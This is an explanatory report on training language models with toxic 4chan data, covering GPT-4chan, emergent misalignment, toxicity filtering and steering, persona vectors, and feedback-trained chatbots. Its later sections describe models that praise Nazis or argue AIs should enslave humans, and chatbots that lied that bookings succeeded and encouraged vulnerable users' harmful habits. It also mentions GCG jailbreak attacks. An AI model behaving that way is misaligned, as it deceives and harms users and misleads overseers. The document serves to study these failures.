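In June 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a model he had trained to imitate one of the most hateful forums on the internet, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, known as /pol/. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on posts from the board. According to The Next Web, there were more than 134.5 million of these posts, covering three and a half years. Kilcher did nothing to discourage the model from reproducing their content. *GPT-4chan*, the model's documentation, which he published under the name ykilcher, states that the model's purpose is to reproduce text as it occurs in the training data.

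Kilcher said the model did this very well, capturing the board's "mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust" and following the context of a discussion. He then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone there. They wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours and more than 30,000 over a few days (The Gradient, 2022). Kilcher said the one-day total was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Users worked out that they were talking to a bot, mainly because it posted so often and in so many threads.

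The response from other researchers was mostly hostile. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, argued that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment, since the message board's users had not agreed to take part. Hugging Face, the website that hosted the model, restricted access and then removed it, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times and copies were circulating elsewhere. On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University released a statement condemning the deployment, which hundreds of researchers and developers signed.

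Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that /pol/ users expect both bots and foul language, that nobody had shown any concrete harm, and that anyone could do the same with models that were already public. He also pointed out that he had not released the bots' code. The point about /pol/ has some force, because 30,000 more hateful posts probably made little difference to that board, but it does not justify giving the model to everyone. The Gradient compares this to publishing a malware kit and arguing a few days later that nobody has been hurt yet. Vee, in *Automated Trolling*, also stresses that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download GPT-4chan and use it to produce more such language. Kilcher could have supplied the model to researchers on request, as he did with the logs of the bots' posts. His own documentation strongly recommended against real-world deployment without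 strict limits.

GPT-4chan is vivid but imprecise evidence about imitation. The Reddit experiment showed whether its model was more or less hateful than its sources, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of GPT-4chan's toxicity with the board's.

### Was GPT-4chan "more truthful"?

According to its documentation, GPT-4chan also does significantly better than GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. If so, training on /pol/ would have had a surprising benefit, and people still cite the result in favour of using 4chan data.

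*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The questions are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in a model's training text. A model that imitates this text better makes these mistakes more often. When asked about the mirror, the smaller versions of GPT-3 gave answers about broken glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In general, the larger models of the time were less truthful than the smaller ones, though more informative.

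The test has two main forms, and their scores aren't comparable. In one, the model writes an answer and people judge whether it contains anything false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. In the other, researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of several prepared answers, some true and some false. One multiple-choice score, MC1, is the share of questions on which the single true answer gets the highest probability. The table compares the two forms. Its GPT-3 figures come from HyperAI's *Truthfulqa*, except the last, which comes from Lin and colleagues.

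| Model | Form of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Multiple choice (MC1) | 22.5% |
| GPT-3, largest version | Multiple choice (MC1) | 21% |
| Random guessing | Multiple choice (MC1) | 22.6% |
| GPT-3, largest version | Written answers | 20.4% true |
| GPT-3, largest version, with a prompt that encourages truthful answers | Written answers | 58% true |

GPT-4chan's 22.5% and GPT-3's 21% are both MC1 scores, so they can be compared. GPT-4chan did no better than random guessing, and its lead over GPT-3 is only about a dozen questions out of 817. The sampling error on each score is about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap this small could easily be luck.

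The comparison is also biased against GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tested many of their questions on its largest version and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. A model can score below chance on such a test because it has learned the misconceptions the test covers. The Gradient suggests that fine-tuning on /pol/ made GPT-4chan forget some of them, which moved its score toward chance. If so, training GPT-J on random strings would also have raised its score.

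GPT-4chan also scored higher on written answers, but that may not mean much either. The benchmark counts an irrelevant reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and its automatic judge was trained on answers from more conventional models. Kilcher later argued that he had wanted to show the benchmark was flawed, which is a more defensible conclusion than the claim in his documentation.

### Later 4chan models

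Hobbyists have continued to train models on 4chan. *GPT4chan Series Release* announces models with 8 and 24 billion weights, trained mostly on posts from 2023. Their maker left /pol/ out of the data, so they do not repeat Kilcher's experiment.

The strongest recent claims concern Assistant_Pepe, a 2026 model series. Its maker, who uses the name SicariusSicariiStuff, reports in *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) that the 70-billion-parameter version beat Meta's own Llama models of the same size on UGI, an independent benchmark that partly measures how willing a model is to answer. On the part meant to measure intelligence, it scored about 35, while Llama 3.1 and 3.3 scored about 31. The maker thinks this strengthens the case for training on 4chan data.

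The comparison can't show that 4chan was responsible, because no control model received the same training with other text in place of the 4chan posts. The page also does not give the share of 4chan text in the mix, and the maker chose the released version from several candidates. According to Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026), the smaller 8B version builds on an "abliterated" model, one already altered to refuse fewer requests. Any gain over ordinary Llama may come partly from that change.

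The 70B model's maker is especially impressed that it solved two trick questions, one of which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Two questions are far too few to show a general ability. A 32B model trained on the same data never got both right, which suggests that the data alone was not enough. A controlled study that pretrained models on measured shares of 4chan text provides much better evidence, mainly on whether developers should filter out such text.

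### When narrow training spreads

In all of these cases, the model's bad behaviour resembles its training text. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples were hateful or about people.

The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included admiration for Nazi leaders and arguments that AIs should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably the better guide to how common the problem was.

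Control experiments help explain why training on insecure code made the model behave badly more broadly. A model trained on secure code stayed normal. So did one trained on the same insecure code after the researchers changed the users' requests to say they needed insecure examples for a computer security class. The code was identical, so the bad behaviour must have depended on what the code implied about the assistant. An assistant that gives a student a flawed example on request is being helpful, while one that slips the flaw in unasked is careless or malicious. Training on the unrequested flaws seems to have made the model more like a careless or malicious assistant in general.

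The model also still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. Another model, trained to comply with such requests, accepted far more of them but gave fewer misaligned answers to the open questions.

Training on bad advice, which is closer to ordinary conversation, can have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on harmful medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

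### The "toxic persona"

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then compared the models' internal signals before and after training.

These signals form a long list of numbers, h, at each point in a text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites h as a sum of simpler parts:

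h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and aᵢ measures how strongly that feature is active. Almost all the aᵢ are zero for any one piece of text, so researchers can often guess what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

Several features became more active in the misaligned models. In pretraining text, the feature with the strongest influence on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious people, including war criminals and fictional villains. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. They tested its effect on behaviour with activation steering, adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the model's activations h while the model ran. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model improved its answers.

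The steering results are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. They also fit the older finding that a single Reddit model could write calm or cruel replies depending on a label. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning can make one of them more prominent. If this is right, fine-tuning on bad car advice makes a model hostile because speakers who deliberately give such advice are often hostile in other ways.

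The evidence about where the feature came from is weaker. The researchers identified the text that activates it, but they did not train a second GPT-4o without that text to see whether the feature would still form. Quotations from villains also appear in novels, histories and news reports, so a developer who removed every abusive forum thread would leave most of them in the training data. Few people would want a model trained without any text about war criminals.

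When OpenAI's researchers mixed correct and incorrect advice, broad misalignment usually appeared only once between a quarter and three quarters of the examples were wrong, depending on the subject. Ordinary conversation contains plenty of bad advice, but seldom that much, and almost none of it is deliberately harmful. However, the feature became more active before misaligned answers showed up in tests, so testing behaviour alone can miss the early stages.

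The misalignment was also easy to reverse, since about 120 examples of secure code returned the insecure-code model to normal on the researchers' tests. In the "brain rot" experiments, by contrast, much more fine-tuning failed to restore a model's reasoning. It may be easier to change which speaker a model imitates than to restore a lost ability, although the two studies used different models and measured different things.

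Work published in 2026 suggests that larger models can also be affected. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which *Nature* published in January as an extended version of the original study, found that the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not require post-training to have first created a well-behaved assistant.

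*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the bad behaviour spreads. The researchers could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back to general misalignment. This was the simpler solution, in that it fitted the training data equally well with a smaller change to the weights.

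## Does removing toxic speech from the training data make a model safer?

Removing toxic text usually makes a base model less toxic, but it can also make the model worse at recognising abuse and at handling text by and about minorities. Most people only use models that have been through post-training, which changes how filtered and unfiltered models compare. In one 2025 experiment, the least toxic output came from a model that researchers had trained on a lot of 4chan text and then steered away from toxicity. Filtering has worked better against dangerous technical knowledge than against abusive language.

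### How developers filter toxic text

The simplest filter is a word list. The original version of C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, excluded every page containing a word on a public list of obscenities. A word list takes little computation to run over billions of pages, but it can't distinguish an insult from a news report that quotes one, and it misses hostility expressed in ordinary words.

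A classifier is more accurate than a word list. It scores each document, and the developer drops those above a chosen cut-off. Researchers often use Perspective API, a Google service trained on forum comments that people had labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. Its scores run from 0 to 1. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, applied it to a version of C4 made without the word-list filter. A cut-off of 0.9 removed 5% of the data, and a cut-off of 0.3 removed 39%. Perspective's documentation recommends anything from 0.3 to 0.9, so two developers who follow it could end up with very different datasets.

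Developers can also drop whole communities from the training data. *GODEL* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft dialogue model that learned partly from Reddit. The team removed messages with blocked words, replies that looked like trolling (for example, heavily downvoted ones), and every subreddit that Reddit had banned or that carried a not-safe-for-work label. This left only 25% of the data. The team still warns that subtler bias remained and that GODEL may give harmful replies, especially to people who try to provoke it. They did not train a version on the unfiltered data, so it is unclear how much the filtering improved safety.

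Removing toxic speech from the training data does not work well alone because toxic text is spread too widely. Facebook's 2020 experiments found that dropping the worst Reddit authors wasted a lot of data. Longpre and colleagues removed all the social sources, only about 1% of the data, from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and the resulting model was about as toxic as before. Removing books, about 7% of the data, was among the changes that reduced toxic output most, because books contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. But books also contain some of the best writing in the collection, and the model answered questions less well without them.

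### What else filters remove

In 2021, two research teams found that making a model less toxic could make it worse at handling the language of minorities. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind combined three methods. They removed training text that the Perspective classifier had flagged, filtered the model's output with another classifier, and steered the model toward less toxic text as it wrote. Their measure of toxic output fell to a sixth of the lowest figure previously reported with toxic prompts, and to a seventeenth with harmless ones. Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic.

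However, the detoxified models were worse at predicting text, and the decline was larger for African-American English than for what the researchers called White-aligned English. It was also larger for text about women than about men, and for text about Hispanic Americans than about other ethnic groups in the study.

The Perspective classifier also became unreliable after strong detoxification. Human raters found almost nothing toxic in the texts it still scored as highly toxic. For one model, 30.2% of these texts contained the word "gay".

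Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger gaps in GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One method, which adjusts the model's internal signals as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English before any detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method.

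The researchers attribute these gaps to biased labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also mentions minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The researchers did not test filtering pretraining data, but a filter using such a classifier would probably remove harmless text for the same reasons. They also cite an example from a released product, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

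Longpre and colleagues tested pretraining filters by training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They then fine-tuned the models on standard tasks, so any consistent difference in the results should come from pretraining. The table shows how toxicity filters on C4 affected the average score on a large set of question-answering tests, compared with the model trained on all the data.

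| Text removed from C4 | Share of data kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | +1.7 |

Longpre and colleagues point out that the losses may simply come from having less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data raised the score, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it. One likely reason is that documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average and scored higher for quality.

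The models trained on data heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic text. The models that identified it best were trained on data from which the least toxic text had been removed. This matters for safety because a chatbot that fails to recognise a veiled insult may agree with it. Filtering for quality raised scores on most tests but also made the models more toxic.

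*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) questions whether even quality filters are worth using when computing power is plentiful. The researchers trained models on samples of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with no filter or with one of five standard filters. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest model did better with most of the filters than without one. But models with at least 330 million weights did best when trained on the unfiltered text for many passes. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, so models trained with it were repeatedly trained on a very small amount of text.

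Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive may produce a better model than training on the text kept by one common filter, once training uses about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is far more than any known training run has used. They measured how well models predicted fairly clean text and did on standard ability tests, so their result weakens the argument that filters make models more capable. It doesn't directly show how toxic the models are.

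### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge pretraining data by how the model behaves after post-training. They hypothesize that a model trained on more toxic text forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which developers can then suppress more precisely.

The argument depends on how models store concepts as directions in their internal signals. A model has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

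Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with another one. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the model's signals 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the harmless direction. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push moves them only 3 units.

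Some entanglement is unavoidable. When N features share M dimensions, and N is larger than M, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

√[ (N − M) / ((N − 1) M) ]

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this gives √(8/44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues also treat this figure as the minimum for the average feature. No real arrangement of 12 directions in 4 dimensions reaches it, because every pair would have to overlap equally. The 12 directions of the type (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) come close, each with an entanglement of 0.5.

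The researchers tested the idea in a tiny model whose internal signals had four dimensions. They trained it on data from three random processes with four states each, which gave 12 features. One process supplied less data than the others, and its features were more entangled. As the researchers added data from that process, the entanglement fell sharply toward the other features' average of around 0.8. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for something unrelated.

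They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from the 4chan board that GPT-4chan imitates, raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points. The training data ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice.

The 4chan text had little effect on general ability. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training data, and 31.4% when it made up 25%. Random guessing would score 25% on the test, so all of these models were weak and the differences may be noise. The average over eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%.

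Li and colleagues measured how clearly the models represented toxicity using probes, which are simple classifiers that take only a model's internal signals as input. Each probe used the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between positions in a text, to classify statements about minorities from the ToxiGen dataset as toxic or harmless. The probes were slightly more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the model trained with none, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The gain was larger among the best heads, which matter for steering.

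This evidence supports the claim that training on 4chan text makes toxicity easier to detect inside the model. It supports the claim about entanglement less strongly, because a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much the toxic direction overlaps with other concepts.

### What steering achieved

Li and colleagues steered the models with inference-time intervention. The method changes the output a of selected attention heads while the model writes, roughly as follows:

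a′ = a − ασd

where d is the direction of toxicity, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α is the strength. They steered 30 of the model's 384 heads, with α set to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong).

Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Perspective scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model's general language ability.

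| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean data, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
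| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but at each steering strength it was less toxic. On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering was lowest in the model trained with 10% 4chan text. It rose with more 4chan text but stayed below the clean model's level.

The strongest steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen, but it seriously degraded the model trained on 4chan, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and its perplexity from about 14 to about 25. Strong steering raised the clean model's perplexity only from about 13 to 18. This result fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, which implies that steering should do less collateral damage in the 4chan model. The same α may have a larger effect on that model because its signals vary more along the toxic direction, but the paper does not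 settle the question.

Comparing settings with similar losses is fairer. The 4chan model with weak steering had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering (2.65 against 2.72) and was much less toxic on ToxiGen, but about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar losses. The 4chan model did better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). It therefore has a real advantage on ToxiGen but little or none on RealToxicityPrompts. The probes that identify toxic heads also used ToxiGen statements, which may explain part of the difference between the tests.

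Prompting the model to be respectful also worked better after training on 4chan. With such a prompt, the 4chan model scored 29.07 on ToxiGen and 24.84 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 32.12 and 31.00 for the clean model, and its loss didn't rise.

The researchers also tried two standard forms of post-training. After DPO on preference pairs, the version with 10% 4chan text scored 27.45 on ToxiGen and 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean version scored 38.86 and 29.67. This is probably the paper's most useful result for developers, because DPO is closer to how they train chatbots and the two versions had nearly the same loss (2.73 against 2.71). The benefit of the 4chan text was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, with ToxiGen scores of 37.62 and 39.27.

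Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. If we treat the two sets of trials as independent, this gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

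### Should developers stop filtering?

One set of small models can't settle whether developers should filter toxic data, though the paper claims to give a definitive answer. The safety benefit of keeping toxic data depends on post-training that someone may skip or remove. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep the steering on, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without steering, which makes it more toxic than a model trained on clean data. Other methods that work only while a model is running have the same weakness, including the one in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), which adjusts the numerical form of the input and doesn't change the weights.

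Scale is another problem. Making 4chan text a tenth of a 10-trillion-token dataset would take a trillion tokens of it, about 180 times as much as Li and colleagues added to their most toxic mixture. Large models may not need the extra text, since GPT-4o still had the "toxic persona" feature even though OpenAI filters hate speech out of its data. Li and colleagues say that 25% is an exaggerated share and that developers should find the best amount by experiment.

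The experiment also doesn't control for the kind of text added. Posts from 4chan are informal, argumentative and conversational as well as toxic, while C4 consists of web pages. A version with the same number of posts from a polite forum would have shown whether the toxicity itself helped.

The toxicity scores all come from Perspective, a classifier. Welbl and colleagues found that its high scores become unreliable after detoxification. Classifiers can also miss replies that are harmful only in context, and heavy steering can produce garbled text that may score as harmless. Human ratings of the steered output would have helped.

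No independent replication of the 4chan experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. A 2025 study by Maini and colleagues also found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made models easier to attack, even after safety training. This makes it more plausible that removing toxic text can make a model less safe, but it does not confirm that 10% is a good amount to add.

### Toxic style and dangerous knowledge

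The closest thing to a rebuttal is research on a different kind of harmful text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether excluding knowledge related to biological weapons from a model's pretraining data can keep the model from gaining it. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

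Their filter has two stages. A word list flags documents with at least two suspicious technical terms, and a small classifier then selects which of these to remove. Over 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so running it used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In one version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

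The researchers tested the models on biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Many of these questions could be guessed without knowing biology, since always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy. The researchers therefore removed those that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the answer options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

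The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That is more than ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those safeguards but didn't restore any of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

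Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone gave them. The filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal signals on harmful subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

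O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works differently for knowledge and for propensities, which are tendencies such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request. Precise technical facts appear in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily guess the facts. Being abusive takes no special knowledge. A model can learn what an insult is from novels, news and arguments, and a short prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring out abusive behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues, which did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

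The distinction is convincing, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation, and nobody has compared the two kinds of filtering in one experiment. The toxicity studies used smaller models and different attacks than *Deep Ignorance*, whose models were not trained as chatbots. A good test would filter abuse from one copy of a dataset and dangerous knowledge from another, train the same model on each, and attack both versions in the same ways.

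The distinction would let developers filter conversational data more selectively. A forum thread might contain both a furious argument and instructions for culturing a pathogen. A developer could remove the instructions, since there is good evidence for filtering that kind of content, and decide separately what to do about the argument.

### Labelling toxic text

Developers can keep toxic text in pretraining but label it, so that the model learns to associate toxic language with the label. Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) proposed two ways to do this. MEDA adds Perspective's toxicity score to each text, for example "toxicity: 0.1". INST puts a sentence before each text that describes it as a toxic or non-toxic post. To request non-toxic text from the trained model, the developer starts the prompt with the label for a score of zero or for a non-toxic post.

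Li and colleagues included both labelling methods in their comparison. On ToxiGen, the score fell from 41.40 for the ordinary clean model to 22.02 with MEDA and 18.99 with INST, about as low as with strong steering of the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, it barely changed, from 31.15 to 28.32 with MEDA and 30.09 with INST. The loss rose to 2.71 and 2.73, possibly because the labels are text that ordinary writing does not contain.

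Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it keeps the information in the training data, so it may avoid some of the losses that Longpre and colleagues found. But the labels come from the same biased classifiers, and a model could learn from them that African-American English is toxic. Labels can also be used to request toxic text. Facebook's style-labelled Reddit model became far more offensive when researchers asked for cruel replies, and anyone who can write the start of a prompt could do the same with a model trained on toxicity labels.

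Other researchers try to reduce what a model learns from toxic text without removing whole documents. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the effect of the worst tokens during training. A smaller model can make these estimates for a larger one, which reduces the compute needed. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites hateful text and trains models on the detoxified version. Rewriting could preserve the subject of a post without its abuse, but it would also give the model fewer examples from which to learn to recognise abuse.

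### Persona vectors

Toxicity filters look for bad language, so they can miss conversations that would teach a model flattery or carelessness with facts. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate, before fine-tuning, which examples would push a model toward a given trait. The paper focuses on three traits, labelled evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up).

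Researchers find the direction for sycophancy by having a model answer the same questions under instructions that encourage flattery and under instructions that discourage it. They average the model's internal signals separately over the flattering and non-flattering answers, then subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is the persona vector. Steering with it can make the model more or less sycophantic.

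They then use the vector to check training data. For a prompt x, let y be the reply in the training data and y′ the reply that the model would have given on its own. With a(x, y) as the model's average internal signals over a reply, the score for the example is

[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v / |v|

If the reply in the data measures 5 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply measures 2 (invented numbers), the example scores 3, which suggests that training on it would make the model more sycophantic. The score subtracts the model's own measurement because training on a flattering answer changes little if the model would already flatter just as much.

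The researchers tested these scores on several datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. They fine-tuned small open models on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring ones and a random selection. Models trained on high-scoring examples generally showed more of the trait, often even after another language model had removed the replies that openly displayed it. The scores can therefore pick out harmful examples that a check of the wording would miss, which could be particularly useful for chat logs.

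The method has drawbacks that a word list or a small classifier doesn't. The model has to write its own reply to every prompt, which takes a lot of compute for millions of conversations, although there are approximations that take less. Someone must also name the trait in advance. The evidence comes from fine-tuning models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the scores would work for pretraining or for much larger models.

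Chen and colleagues also found that they could protect a model from acquiring an unwanted trait by adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removing the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. In their tests, this preserved general ability better than steering the finished model. The resulting model also needs no steering in use, whereas Li and colleagues' steered models become toxic again as soon as someone turns the steering off.

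## Can a system learn to manipulate people from their conversations?

Some models trained on simulated users' approval have learned to manipulate those users, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered real users. A model could learn manipulation by copying the flattery, guilt trips and sales tricks that people use on each other in its training text, or by finding that users reward it for manipulating them.

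There is much stronger evidence that models discover manipulation during training than that they copy it from conversations. Researchers have trained models on approval and measured what changed, but the evidence for copying is mostly indirect. A model trained on Reddit wrote cruel replies when researchers asked for them, so it could presumably write manipulative ones too. But no study seems to have varied the amount of manipulative speech in a model's training conversations and measured how much the model manipulates people.

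Learning to imitate manipulative conversation probably makes it easier for a model to learn manipulation from feedback. Training on feedback can only reinforce replies that the model already produces occasionally, and a model trained on a lot of conversation can produce many manipulative ones.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training, and used language models to simulate the users in four settings.

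| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | A ticket or reservation, although the booking tool always fails | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | Help deciding whether to try something, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
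| Political questions | A view on a political topic | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

In most settings, another copy of Llama rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from preference pairs. Then they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They had about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never received the same one twice and could not memorise what worked.

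Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown any. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, developed similar problems. Harmful behaviour also spread between settings. For example, a chatbot trained only on the risky-action conversations lied about bookings.

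### Targeting the few who can be fooled

Most people who confide in a chatbot about a gambling problem would probably not reward it for telling them to gamble more. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users, described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement, while the others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

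For example, suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 0.60 from everyone, and a manipulative answer earns 0.90 from the vulnerable 2% and 0.20 from the rest.

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.600 |
| Manipulate everyone | 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.214 |
| Manipulate only the vulnerable | 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.606 |

Training that maximises average reward favours manipulating only vulnerable people. This raises average reward by 0.006 compared with honesty, so a developer who watches average satisfaction would see a tiny improvement and no cause for concern.

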